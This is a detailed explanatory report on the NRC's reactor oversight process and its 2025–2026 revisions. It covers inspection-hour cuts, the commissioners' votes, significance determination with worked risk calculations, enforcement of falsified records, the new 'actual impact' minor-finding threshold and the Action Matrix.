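Licensees can also improve their drill scores by holding more drills. A plant with 44 successes in 50 opportunities scores 88 percent and is rated White. Twenty more successes raise its score to 91 percent and its rating to Green. NRC staff considered capping the number of drills that could count, but decided that they wanted a struggling plant to practice more. They were more concerned that a licensee might coach the same small team through rehearsals every time. The participation indicator discourages this by tracking how many key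 staff have taken part.

In these cases, an indicator's usefulness depends on whether the easiest way to improve the number also improves safety. Running more drills probably improves safety, up to a point. Requesting an exemption doesn't, although it may be justified when the rules fit a plant badly. Grand Gulf in Mississippi, for example, sought a one-time exemption for scrams connected with a turbine control upgrade.

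### The abandoned revision of 2025

In *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (June 2025), NRC staff proposed the first comprehensive review of the indicators since 2006. Plants now collect far more data than they did in 2000, and the staff hoped to turn some of it into new indicators that would cover more of each cornerstone. The staff would then reduce inspections where the new indicators gave reasonable coverage.

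By February 2026 the NRC staff had dropped their plan for a wholesale revision of the performance indicators. They had concluded soon after starting, and after meetings with industry, that it would not bring the expected benefits. Companies had told them that the NRC already had access to plant data that could guide its inspections without new indicators. The staff turned to the inspection program instead and planned to review indicators case by case from January 2026.

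The industry's point has some merit, since inspectors can use data without assigning it a color rating. But data used this way does not commit the NRC to a response, as a published indicator with a fixed threshold does. The change of plan also removed part of the original case for fewer inspections, which was that better indicators would first show where inspectors could do less. The staff later recommended large cuts without those indicators, relying mainly on the fleet's improved record.

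In April 2026, *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) argued on behalf of NEI for a smaller change, abolishing the indicator for scrams with complications, such as a loss of the main water supply to the steam system. Every such scram already counts in the general scram indicator, and inspectors follow up every unplanned scram. The definition of a scram with complications also causes trouble, and accounted for four of the eight questions that licensees had submitted since 2022.

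Riti is right that the indicator is hard to apply, but it does not simply duplicate the general scram indicator. A plant with two complicated scrams in 8,000 critical hours scores only 1.75 on the general indicator, which is Green, while the indicator for complications turns White and triggers a supplemental inspection. When the NRC staff developed the indicator, they checked it against scrams they had separately identified as significant, and it flagged all those for which they had enough information. Without it, the NRC would have to rely on inspection alone to distinguish a smooth shutdown from a difficult one.

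The staff also recommended ending *Performance Indicator Verification* (2025), the NRC's separate procedure for checking licensees' figures. Its important parts would move into the inspection of how a plant finds and fixes problems, the guidance for resident inspectors' routine monitoring, and the emergency preparedness inspections. The NRC reported that the procedure had produced very few violations or findings. Most involved data validation and reporting, and very few changed an indicator's color in a way that moved a plant in the Action Matrix. Inspectors said the work took more time than its safety significance warranted.

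The staff still called verification fundamental to the ROP, and making it part of other work would let inspectors concentrate on the figures that matter most at a given plant. The objection is that a low error rate under regular checking is weak evidence that errors would stay low with less checking. Licensees have a reason to be careful because they know an inspector may compare their figures with plant records. Resident inspectors would probably still notice if a licensee left out a scram, because a reactor shutdown is hard to miss. They would be much less likely to notice omitted repair hours for a diesel generator, or a drill failure recorded as a success, without checking the data.

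## Baseline inspection and the resident inspectors

Resident inspectors spend part of their day on what the NRC calls plant status, which means touring the plant, reading logs, and keeping up with equipment problems and planned work. A resident can learn of a diesel repair from the control room log on the morning it starts, without waiting for the quarterly indicators. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) does not count time spent on plant status as direct inspection, because it is meant to help the residents decide what to inspect.

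If the resident inspectors learn that the licensee will take apart one of its two diesel generators on Wednesday, they can check whether it has assessed the added risk and postponed any work on the other generator. The NRC procedure *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026) requires at least 12 such checks a year at a site with two reactors, and this one would count. The residents also do most of the early inspection when something goes wrong at the plant.

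Inspectors pick their samples by risk instead of at random. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that a licensee's processes are effective if they deal properly with the most significant items. This is an efficient way to look for serious faults, but the NRC cannot use it to estimate how common faults are in the rest of the plant, as it could with a random sample. Inspection procedures do not bind the licensee, so an inspector who presses a plant to meet a requirement found only in a procedure could be imposing a backfit.

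### Keeping a resident independent

An inspector who spends years at one plant may come to see it as its staff do, or hesitate to criticize people she meets every day. The NRC therefore limits how long a resident can stay at one plant, and for many years the limit was seven years. Federal ethics rules also bar NRC inspectors from owning stock in the companies they regulate. Other rules stop the licensee from managing what the residents see. Under 10 CFR 50.70, the licensee must give them free office space and the same access as regular plant employees, and it must keep its staff from announcing that an inspector has arrived.

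The NRC may be loosening the limit on a resident's stay. Its staff recommended longer tours in 2025, and the NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2025 Commission Papers* lists a record on the proposal dated September 16 of that year. In June 2026 the agency raised the maximum from seven years to ten for residents at nuclear fuel facilities and added guidance on their objectivity, according to the NRC's *Change Notice 26-028* (2026). Longer tours preserve knowledge of the plant and leave fewer posts to fill. Vacancies are a problem, and the NRC reported that seven resident offices fell below 90 percent staffing in 2025, though that was better than in earlier years. But longer tours also give an inspector more time to get used to a plant's faults.

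Visiting inspectors are another safeguard. They are specialists, mostly from the NRC's regional offices, who inspect radiation safety, security and emergency preparedness in depth and carry out the large engineering inspections. They know their subjects better than the resident inspectors do and can compare one plant with another, though they know the plant itself less well.

### The corrective action program

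A worker who notices fuel dripping from a diesel generator files a report in the plant's corrective action program. Other staff rank the problem by importance, look for the cause, assign a repair and later check that it worked. A plant's staff typically file thousands of these reports a year, most of them about minor problems.

The NRC inspects this program because it relies on the program to catch problems that its own sampling misses. The agency also closes the least serious violations once the licensee has entered them in the program. Inspectors report minor problems to the licensee and do not track them afterward. If the program works badly, problems that the NRC itself found may go uncorrected. The NRC's reliance on the program is growing because the 2026 revision also raises the threshold at which inspectors document a finding.

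The current version of the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), the procedure for inspecting this program, took effect on September 1, 2026. Like other baseline procedures, it sets a minimum number of samples and a budget of hours.

| Part of the procedure | Frequency | Minimum samples | Budget per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks made during other baseline inspections | Ongoing | None | 10–15% of the time for those inspections |
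| Review of trends | Twice a year | 2 | 20–24 hours |
| Follow-up of selected problems | Every year | 7 | 90–110 hours |
| Team inspection | Every three years | 1 | 64–81 hours |

In the yearly follow-up, each sample is a problem that an inspector examines in depth. The budget covers seven to nine problems, at about 12 hours each. Suppose a fuel pump on one diesel fails, the mechanics replace it, and the new pump fails four months later. An inspector who chooses this problem would read the licensee's analysis of the cause and check whether it explains both failures. She would also find out whether anyone had looked at the pump on the other diesel.

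The trend review covers problems that look small individually. Inspectors look for repeated work orders, long backlogs and decisions to leave a defective part in use. They may also be suspicious of a department that reports very few problems, since its staff may have set too high a bar for reporting.

An inspector completes the procedure by doing the required samples, however long they take. The estimated hours are only for planning, although managers are expected to look into large differences from the estimate. Until mid-2025, inspectors normally aimed for an average number of samples, which was above the minimum. Now they do the minimum unless there is a reason to do more, such as poor performance by the licensee. They can do fewer than the minimum if the plant has nothing risky enough to inspect.

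The NRC also expects its managers to offset any addition to the inspection program with a cut elsewhere. This keeps the total from growing, but an inspection added in response to a new accident may have to replace an older one.

The NRC uses licensees' self-assessments to decide where to look, but not to replace or reduce its own inspections. If a plant hosts an outside review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency, however, the NRC halves this procedure once, to the extent that the team reviewed the same areas.

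### A smaller baseline program

Congress and the president pressed the NRC to revise these inspections. Section 507 of the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on advanced nuclear power, required the NRC to report to Congress on specific improvements to its oversight and inspection. Section 5(g) of Executive Order 14300 went further, directing the agency to revise the ROP and its security rules to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks.

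The NRC staff's main proposal, made in the February 2026 paper SECY-26-0014, would cut direct inspection from 2,018 hours per site each year to 1,245.

| Area | Current hours | Proposed hours | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 38% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 48% |
| Problem identification, indicator checks and event follow-up | 327 | 165 | 50% |
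| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 38% |

The paper's text estimates the current total at 2,012 hours for a site with two pressurized water reactors, the most common American type. This report uses the 2,018 hours in the paper's comparison table because only the table splits the hours by area. The percentages above come from the table's hours and differ slightly from some of the staff's printed figures.

The program required about 2,165 hours in 2000, so on the staff's account it had hardly changed in 25 years. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* called this comparison somewhat misleading, noting that the hours had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. The staff's proposal would cut inspection almost in half from that peak.

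The staff argued that plants perform much better than they did in 2000 and that some inspection procedures overlap or reveal few problems. They used AI tools to help look for overlaps. Flood protection, for example, had its own procedure, although inspectors already walked through many of the same areas when they checked for storm damage or made sure equipment was correctly aligned. Inspections of operators' refresher training had not revealed performance problems, so the staff proposed that inspectors observe fewer tests. They also proposed inspecting several parts of emergency preparedness every two years instead of every year.

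The staff acknowledged several drawbacks. Without large teams studying a plant's design, inspectors might miss hidden faults. With fewer hours, they could be slower to notice early signs of decline. Greater freedom in choosing samples could lead regions to inspect differently, which was one of the complaints about SALP. Inspectors would also learn less from one another.

These costs are hard to weigh because the staff conceded that they could not work out exactly how many hours of inspection the NRC needs to assess a plant. The 38 percent is therefore the sum of many judgments about separate procedures. A procedure that finds little may be unnecessary, but plants may also do well in an area partly because they expect an inspection there.

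The revision also changes the residents' job. Their own procedures would take 232 fewer hours a year at each site. The staff expected them to spend 40 to 80 of the freed hours on the new engineering inspection and another 60 on subjects such as security, emergency preparedness and operator training. The remaining 90 to 130 or so would go mainly to extra inspections and to filling gaps, because the cuts are likely to shrink the regional offices.

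Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, supported most of the plan but worried about this added burden. He argued that residents need specialists to call on and training for work that specialists used to do. The commissioners later ordered the training. Crowell doubted that short courses could replace experience. He also warned that licensing was again drawing the agency's attention and resources, as it had before Three Mile Island.

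### What the commissioners changed

The commissioners approved most of the proposal on March 25, 2026, but altered two inspections. Herrera (2026), the agency's acting secretary, set out their instructions in *Staff Requirements*.

One was the team inspection of the corrective action program, which had reviewed every two years how well each plant found and fixed problems. The staff wanted to drop the routine visit, give its work to the resident inspectors, and send a team only when there was cause for concern. Over ten years, the problem-identification procedure had produced 972 findings, more than any other procedure. Only 12 were White, and none came from the team inspection.

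That evidence is weaker than it looks. Twelve is a small number, and the residents work at the plant all year while the team came only occasionally. If the team had accounted for a tenth of the chances to find a White problem, it would still have found none of the 12 about 28 percent of the time:

0.9<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.28.

The one-tenth figure is hypothetical, but a share of this kind is the right comparison. Crowell also objected that the staff had misjudged the inspection's purpose, which is to check whether the licensee's system works so that the licensee can deal with a problem before it becomes White. He described a related concern in a staff dissent, that abolishing the team while documenting fewer small findings could leave problems unnoticed until they became serious.

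In *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Wright wanted to keep the team inspection because the resident inspectors could not offer a fresh perspective. Crowell, Marzano and Weaver favored a compromise, according to *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, and the commissioners adopted it. The compromise keeps the team inspection but holds it every three years, with two fewer members, and limits it to the corrective action program.

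The NRC has since cut the team's hours further. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, Obadina and Siwy's slides explaining the decision, gave the team 105 to 121 hours per visit. The NRC then cut the visit to one week, so the September procedure allows only 64 to 81 hours.

In the other change, the commissioners cut engineering inspections more than the staff had proposed. Under the program that began in 2023, each plant received one inspection of 490 hours and three of 210 hours each over four years, an average of 280 hours a year. The staff proposed a single 175-hour inspection every year. The commissioners kept the 175 hours but scheduled the inspection every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year, nearly 80 percent less than under the 2023 program.

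Engineering inspections look for faults that ordinary operation may never expose, such as a backup pump that runs in every test but would be too weak in a real accident. Marzano argued that the low significance of most findings should not count against the inspections, because inspectors are trying to learn how close equipment is to failing. Recent inspections had uncovered poor preventive maintenance, testing and design control. Marzano and Crowell wanted to keep the yearly visit. Chairman Ho Nieh proposed making the new inspection triennial, and Wright supported him. Weaver proposed running it for two years first. Going by these written votes, the decision allowed fewer inspection hours than three of the five commissioners had initially wanted.

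The NRC defines "triennial" as at least once in each fixed three-year period, so a plant inspected at the start of one period and the end of the next could go nearly six years between triennial inspections. The regions may well space the inspections more evenly, but the definition does not require it.

### Hours and dates after the decision

The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, a fact sheet on the decision, kept the figure of 38 percent. A rough calculation gives a larger cut. The change to engineering inspections removes about 117 hours a year from the proposed 1,245, and the surviving team inspection adds back 21 to 27. That leaves

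1,245 − 117 + 21 to 27 = 1,149 to 1,155 hours,

or about 43 percent less than 2,018. This assumes that the NRC uses the minimum budgets and changes nothing else.

The changes took effect in stages:

| Change | In effect |
|---|---|
| Minimum number of samples becomes the norm | July 1, 2025 |
| Narrower follow-up of plant events | September 3, 2025 |
| Revised baseline program, including the triennial engineering inspection | July 1, 2026 |
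| Triennial team inspection at 64–81 hours | September 1, 2026 |

The NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026) sets the July date for the engineering change and allows up to 210 hours per visit, so some plants will receive a little more inspection time than estimated above.

The commissioners had told the staff to review the 2023 engineering program after four years. They canceled that review and asked instead for a review of the new program 24 months after it starts. Because the new inspection runs on a three-year cycle, some plants may not have had it by then. The staff plan a wider assessment by December 2028. The commissioners said they could adjust the program if safety performance declined significantly.

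Less NRC inspection also leaves more to the industry's own checks. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's account of the changes, partly credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that evaluates plants, for the fleet's good record. Crowell agreed that INPO's work was valuable but said it could not replace independent oversight. One reason is that INPO does not publish its plant evaluations, so the public cannot judge them. The commissioners asked the staff to review the NRC's agreement with INPO after the 2028 assessment.

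### Security drills

In a force-on-force exercise, mock attackers try to get past a plant's guards and reach equipment whose loss could cause a meltdown. The NRC has led such exercises since 1991, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress required them at every plant every three years, according to Oil & Gas 360's *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants*. The NRC cut the number of exercises in each inspection from three to two in 2014, when it also began to observe an exercise run by the licensee, and the number later fell to one.

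NRC staff proposed going back to two force-on-force exercises per plant, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), but the commissioners refused. Under their April 2, 2026, decision, recorded in Safford's memo *Staff Requirements* (2026), the NRC will conduct one exercise per plant during the current three-year cycle. After that, it will only observe one that the licensee conducts. Nuclear News reports that the phaseout of NRC-conducted exercises will end in 2028. The staff must submit a transition plan by June of that year.

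The decision is part of a wider revision that replaces eight of the eleven security inspection procedures with two new ones. The NRC says the new security program will use about half the resources of the old one and focus on how well a plant's security works overall instead of on a list of separate requirements. Residents will continue to observe daily security.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objected that the NRC was giving up an independent test that Congress had mandated. At present the NRC provides the mock attackers and the laser equipment that records hits. The objection is strong because a licensee that supplied both would have a reason to choose an attack its guards could stop, and an observer might not be able to tell that a harder attack would have succeeded.

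On the other hand, the licensee knows its weak points better than anyone, and it may test them more honestly if a poor result brings no penalty. This was part of the commissioners' thinking when they told the staff to treat exercises as a way to learn about weaknesses and correct them. But they also gave licensees a larger role in writing the attack scenarios, including for the exercises the NRC still conducts.

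## How the significance of a finding is determined

Suppose a plant runs one of its two diesel generators for a whole day, a test it does every year or two. Five hours in, a coupling on the fuel pump works loose and the engine stops. The diesel had passed its monthly tests, but those last only about an hour. Mechanics had refitted the coupling 30 days earlier, using a procedure that left out how tight the bolts should be.

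The resident inspector now has an issue of concern, the NRC's term for a well-defined observation that may affect safety or security. The agency may rate it White or Yellow, or not record it at all, depending on whether the licensee should have prevented the problem and how much the problem mattered.

### Whether the licensee should have prevented it

An issue of concern is a performance deficiency if the licensee failed to meet a requirement or standard, and should have prevented the problem because it could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. Under the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026), standards include the licensee's own procedures and the initiatives its industry has committed to, because inspectors can generally assume that the licensee means to follow both.

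The deficiency is the cause of the problem, so in this example it is the inadequate procedure rather than the diesel's failure. Inspectors don't trace the cause further back, for example to a badly run maintenance department, because the NRC treats organizational weaknesses as cross-cutting areas.

If the coupling had broken because of a flaw in the metal that no reasonable check would have found, there would be no performance deficiency and no color, even though the plant would have been without the diesel for just as long. The NRC could still act, but only through a backfit, a new regulation or its program for problems common to many plants. A color therefore measures the effect of a licensee's failure, not the plant's total risk, and a plant with only Green findings can still have a serious design weakness that was nobody's fault.

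Some issues stall at this stage because nobody is sure what the license requires. Inspectors can drop such an issue if it would be Green at worst and settling it would take too much work. Once an inspection visit is over, managers review the open issues every week to decide which are worth pursuing. They should also consider dropping an issue once headquarters staff have spent 16 hours on it. The NRC does not allow an issue to be dropped merely because the licensee disagrees with the inspector. The rule saves effort on small matters, but it leaves the requirement unclear, so the next inspector may run into the same question.

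### The risk thresholds

A performance deficiency becomes a finding only if it is more than minor. The deficiency here easily qualifies because the diesel could not do its job. The inspector then works through screening questions and rates most findings Green at this stage. A typical question is whether equipment was out of action for longer than the technical specifications allow. The diesel was out for thirty days, well beyond the usual limit of 72 hours, so this finding needs a detailed risk evaluation, normally with one of the NRC's regional risk specialists. The NRC originally had an intermediate step in which staff looked up the risk in tables prepared in advance for each plant.

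The specialist estimates how much the deficiency raised core damage frequency above the plant's normal level. She may also estimate how much it raised the frequency of large early releases, which are accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) sets thresholds ten times stricter for these releases than for core damage.

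| Color | Rise in core damage frequency, per year | Rise in large early release frequency, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 1 in a million | up to 1 in 10 million |
| White | above 1 in a million, up to 1 in 100,000 | above 1 in 10 million, up to 1 in a million |
| Yellow | above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | above 1 in a million, up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Red | above 1 in 10,000 | above 1 in 100,000 |

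The NRC still considers a licensee's performance acceptable at Yellow, though with a significant loss of safety margin. Red is the only level at which it says the loss may be unacceptable.

Now take some invented figures for the diesel. The plant's core damage frequency is normally 2 in 100,000 per year, and with this diesel out of action it is 8 in 100,000. The difference is 6 in 100,000 per year, but it applies only while the diesel cannot run. A fault that lasted 30 days therefore adds

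0.00006 × 30 ÷ 365 = 0.0000049,

or 4.9 in a million, which is White. If the mechanics had refitted the coupling 90 days before the test, the fault would have added

0.00006 × 90 ÷ 365 = 0.0000148,

or about 1.5 in 100,000, which is Yellow. At this plant, the finding would be Green if the fault lasted six days or less, White up to about 60 days, and Yellow after that. It could not reach Red, because the NRC's practice is to count at most one year and a full year would add only 6 in 100,000.

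The stricter thresholds are needed mainly for faults in the containment building. A containment valve that cannot close does not make core damage any more likely, so it would always be Green if core damage were the only measure. But suppose that the open valve would turn one core damage accident in ten into a large early release. At the same plant, a 90-day fault would add

0.00002 × 0.1 × 90 ÷ 365 = 0.00000049,

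or about one in two million, which is White. If a second valve on the same line still worked and the path out of containment was otherwise sound, the finding would screen to Green, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

### Disputes over time and recovery

The arithmetic is simple, but the licensee and the NRC can disagree about every number in it. They often disagree about exposure time, the period in which the equipment could not do its job, including repair time. The maintenance records give the date when the coupling fault began, but in other cases there is often no such date.

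Suppose instead that vibration from a badly fitted bracket cracked a fuel line, and that the crack would stop the engine only in a long run. The last successful long run was 100 days ago, and the repair took four days. If the line cracked right after that run, the exposure time is 104 days and the increase is 1.7 in 100,000, which is Yellow. If it could have cracked at any time since the run, NRC analysts usually assume it cracked halfway through the 100 days. The exposure time is then 54 days and the increase is 8.9 in a million, which is White. The color may therefore depend on whether a metallurgist can tell when the crack formed.

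Operators might also have restarted the diesel. If in half the accidents where the 90-day coupling fault mattered the crew could have tightened the coupling and restarted the engine in time, the increase would fall by half, to 7.4 in a million, and the finding would be White instead of Yellow. Even a one-in-three chance of recovery would change the color. Before giving credit for recovery, an analyst would want to know whether the crew could have reached the engine and had the time, tools, training and written procedure to fix it. A licensee may point out that its mechanics fixed the coupling in an hour, but they had working lights and no accident in progress.

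Other assumptions raise the estimate. The mechanics may have used the same poor procedure on the second diesel. If that possibility raises core damage frequency during the fault from 8 to 12 in 100,000, the estimate for a 45-day fault rises from 7.4 in a million (White) to 12 in a million (Yellow), even if the second diesel later turns out to be fine.

The NRC calls its approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based", meaning that staff consider evidence besides the calculated figure. It also tells them to decide on the best information available instead of waiting for a better study. Both policies are sensible because the models are not accurate enough to distinguish 9 in a million from 11 in a million. But a finding at 9 is White and a finding at 11 is Yellow, and the color affects how much extra inspection the plant gets. A licensee near a threshold therefore has a good reason to pay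 for engineers who can challenge an assumption.

### Preliminary color, conference and appeal

When a finding may be worse than Green, NRC managers take over from the inspector. A review board can meet early to agree on what the deficiency was and how long the work should take. Later, the Significance and Enforcement Review Panel chooses a preliminary color, which is final if it is Green.

If the panel expects to rate the finding higher, the licensee gets a chance to respond. Morgan Lewis reports that under the 2026 revision, the NRC official in charge can first hold a "choice call" with the licensee. The licensee can ask for a preliminary letter and then reply in writing or at a regulatory conference. If it has nothing to add, it can proceed directly to the final color, which saves several weeks of work on an undisputed finding.

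At a conference, the licensee can bring its own engineers and risk model. It might argue that the crew had practiced restarting the diesel and would have managed it in twenty minutes. The public can usually watch, except when the finding concerns security. The panel then considers the new information, and the NRC issues a final color by letter.

The licensee has 30 days to appeal, provided that it used its earlier chance to respond. The grounds are narrow. The licensee can argue that the staff departed from their own guidance or overlooked facts about the plant, but not simply that it prefers a different risk model. The NRC last revised the appeal procedure in November 2024, so the 2026 changes did not change it.

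The NRC aims to finish all this within 255 days of identifying the issue. In the meantime, the technical specifications require the licensee to repair the diesel or shut down, whatever the color turns out to be. But residents near the plant may wait most of a year for the NRC's final view of how serious the fault was.

### Security, emergency plans and radiation

The NRC uses rules to assign colors to findings about security, emergency planning and radiation exposure, because core damage frequency is of little use for them. A pump's failure rate can be estimated from the records of many pumps, but the likelihood of an attack can't be estimated the same way, because an attacker chooses when and where to strike. An emergency plan limits the harm after core damage but doesn't make the damage less likely. Workers can receive too much radiation even when the reactor is working properly.

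The NRC's *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026) bases the rating of a security finding on whether the plant can protect itself against the design basis threat, the kind of attack the NRC requires it to be able to defeat. Cybersecurity has its own method. The NRC used to restrict access to this method but decided in May 2026 that it did not contain sensitive information, according to *Change Notice 26-021* (2026).

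The significance of a finding about an emergency plan depends on which part of the plan failed and how badly. The NRC gives the most weight to functions such as recognizing how serious an accident is, notifying the authorities, and advising them on how to protect the public. It revised this method too in 2026, partly to make the levels of significance clearer (NRC, *Change Notice 26-022*, 2026).

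For workers' radiation safety, inspectors look for doses that the licensee should have prevented, for example by marking off a radioactive area or doing a survey. For public radiation safety, they follow a set of connected decision diagrams. One problem can go through several branches, and the NRC uses the most serious result. If a badly packed shipment of waste comes out Green on one branch and White on another, the finding is White.

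These rules have an advantage over risk models because a licensee can usually work out the color itself and has fewer assumptions to dispute. But no calculation shows that a White finding for a faulty emergency plan is as serious as one for a failed diesel generator. NRC staff judged them equivalent, and they can revise that judgment. The staff reported that findings worse than Green have been about 70 percent less common since 2015 than in 2000–2014. They attributed some of the drop to a re-evaluation of the security thresholds, so that part reflects a change in the ratings rather than better plant performance.

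The same thing may now happen with radiation. In August 2026 the NRC decided that a substantial potential for overexposure or a compromised ability to measure workers' doses would no longer make a finding about workers' safety worse than Green. According to the NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026), these conditions now show only that a deficiency is more than minor, so a lapse that would once have been White could be Green. The agency also stopped rating licensees on whether they keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, a long-standing principle that Executive Order 14300 had told it to reconsider. Four days later, the NRC's *Change Notice 26-036* (2026) removed the same principle from the method for public radiation safety and changed the ratings for releases and transportation.

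### Why lying has a separate track

A mechanic might sign a form saying he checked a coupling that he never looked at. If the coupling happens to be tight, core damage frequency has not changed, and a risk model would rate the lapse at zero. But an agency that inspects only a sample has to rely on the licensee's records, so a false record is serious even if the equipment works.

The NRC handles such cases through "traditional enforcement", so called because it predates the ROP. It covers the deliberate, harmful and obstructive violations for which the NRC mostly reserves its fines. Under the NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026), it also covers violations that involve no performance deficiency. Each violation gets a severity level instead of a color, and level IV is the least severe.

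Inspectors watch for signs that a violation was willful, but they cannot decide whether it was. The NRC's Office of Investigations gathers the facts, and the agency's lawyers make the decision. This protects the people involved, since a finding of willfulness can end a career.

One event can raise both kinds of question. If the coupling was loose and the mechanic had falsified the check, the NRC normally pursues only the enforcement case if the technical problem would be Green or minor. If the technical problem might be worse than Green, the panel's voting members decide whether to pursue the technical finding, the enforcement case, or both. The separation stops an inspector from inflating a small technical fault because she suspects dishonesty. It also means that the fault may not be assigned a color.

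### The "actual impact" test of 2026

The NRC's most disputed change was at the bottom of the scale, where inspectors decide whether a deficiency is minor or more than minor. Licensees must correct every violation, but inspection reports do not usually describe the minor ones.

Until May 2026, inspectors asked a few general questions, including whether a deficiency could "reasonably be viewed as a precursor to a significant event", whether it could lead to a more significant safety concern, and whether it adversely affected the objective of a cornerstone. The NRC never defined these phrases, and its *Summary of the Staff’s Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* concedes that staff with similar training could read them differently. Inspectors also had a list of examples, but some relied on equally vague ideas, such as a "reasonable doubt" about whether equipment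 would work.

The new test took effect on May 18, 2026. It generally requires an actual impact, which the NRC staff defined separately for each cornerstone.

| Cornerstone | What makes a deficiency more than minor |
|---|---|
| Initiating events | It caused a scram or another significant upset |
| Mitigating systems and barrier integrity | It made equipment or a barrier inoperable or unavailable, or an error in the design analysis removed the basis for presuming that it would work |
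| Emergency preparedness | It weakened one of the most important functions of the emergency plan |
| Occupational and public radiation safety | It led to an unplanned exposure or release, broke a limit, created a realistic potential for overexposure, or defeated a protective measure |
| Security | It impaired the plant's response to an attack or seriously weakened control over who gets in |

The word "actual" is a little misleading, since a realistic potential for overexposure is enough. But the test is stricter than the old one, which let an inspector document a problem that might have made a future scram more likely. Such a problem now usually counts as minor unless it caused a scram.

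Under the new guidance, a slightly loose coupling on the diesel is minor if the engine could plainly have run for as long as an accident required. Going by the examples that Morgan Lewis gives from the guidance, the finding is Green if the licensee had to repair the coupling, add a temporary clamp or redo its analysis before it could rely on the engine. A licensee could still argue that it redid the analysis as a precaution and didn't need to.

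The staff's case for the change rests mainly on consistency. In 2015 they trained inspectors to apply the old test in the same way, which brought the regions closer together, but the effect faded as people left. The record of Green findings gives the staff's case some support. Findings that came to light through events such as a failed test or an unplanned shutdown fell by 25 to 50 percent over 20 years. Findings that depended on an inspector noticing something fell much more steeply between 2015 and 2020, then rose again. If the only cause had been plants getting better and then worse, the two should have moved more closely together. The pandemic explains part of the swing, since it kept inspectors away in 2020, but changes in how people interpreted the test probably explain some of it too.

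This is a good argument for a clear threshold, but it does not show that the threshold had to be higher. The NRC could have kept recording losses of safety margin and defined how large a loss had to be to count.

The staff also argued that the change would help the public. A calculation error with no effect on the plant and a fault that disabled a pump could both be Green, so readers of an inspection report could not easily tell them apart. A Green finding should now indicate a more significant problem. But there will be fewer Green findings, as the NRC expects, and the public cannot normally read the corrective action programs where the other problems will be recorded. To partly make up for this, the staff promised that each inspection report would list "noteworthy" corrective action documents, with a short description of each problem. The list is meant mainly to help later inspectors check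 the repairs, and an entry on it does not count as enforcement.

The staff compared their plan with practice at five other federal agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration, and found that most handled small violations informally. That supports lighter penalties more than less documentation, because some of the informal tools the staff listed, such as warning letters and observation forms, still put the problem in writing.

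The strongest objection is that strict criteria could miss early warnings. A part that keeps wearing out, or a margin that shrinks every year, may have no actual impact until the equipment fails. The NRC staff acknowledged that strict criteria could hide such patterns, especially if a licensee restores equipment quickly without fixing the cause. In response, they widened an early draft to count all inoperable equipment and allowed exceptions for problems that are new, keep coming back, or involve a large loss of margin. But an inspector needs agreement from headquarters to use an exception, and the staff expected exceptions to be rare.

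Combining small problems into a larger judgment has always been hard. In 1999 the commissioners told the NRC staff to stop working on a system for analyzing the combined risk of many such problems. But anyone could read a plant's Green findings and look for a pattern. Now only the licensee and inspectors who search its records will be able to see some of that pattern.

The staff's paper came with a formal non-concurrence, meaning that at least one part of the agency refused to endorse the new screening test. Judging by the sign-off sheet, it probably came from Region III, the NRC's office for the Midwest. The agency has not published the text. According to Crowell, the objection was that the new test and the loss of the team inspection would together be a major departure from a system in which oversight increases gradually. The commissioners addressed half of this objection by keeping the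 team inspection.

When the staff assessed the combined effect of fewer inspections and fewer documented findings, they gave four reasons why the NRC would still notice a plant's safety culture getting worse. The first was the yearly engineering inspection, which the commissioners then changed to once every three years, so the staff's reassurance applies to a program that the NRC did not adopt.

Still, no commissioner whose vote is described here opposed the new test. Weaver accepted the staff's view that it would not weaken oversight. Commissioner Marzano agreed on the condition that licensees fix the problems inspectors find. Crowell pointed out that nobody knows yet how many problems will drop out of the reports. He asked for a first review of the threshold by the end of 2027, and for a later one in which staff would check corrective action programs to see how licensees had treated the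 problems that now count as minor. The instructions Herrera sent to the staff approved the new test but did not set a separate date for reviewing it.

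## The Action Matrix

After the NRC settles a plant's colors, agency managers look up the response in the Action Matrix. The same table covers every operating reactor, so a utility can see in advance how much extra inspection a Yellow finding will bring and which NRC officials it will have to meet with.

The version below comes from the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (Inspection Manual Chapter 0305, May 14, 2026). Except where noted in the table, Whites, Yellows and Reds can be either findings or performance indicators. The executive director for operations is the NRC's top staff official.

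| Column | What puts a plant there | Extra inspection | Who takes charge at the NRC | How the plant gets out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Everything is Green, apart from any White findings that the licensee identified itself | None | Branch chief or division director, through a routine yearly letter | Not applicable |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or more other Whites | Procedure 95001 | Branch chief or division director, who meets the licensee | Passes the 95001 inspection |
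| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow | Procedure 95002 | Head of the regional office | Passes the 95002 inspection |
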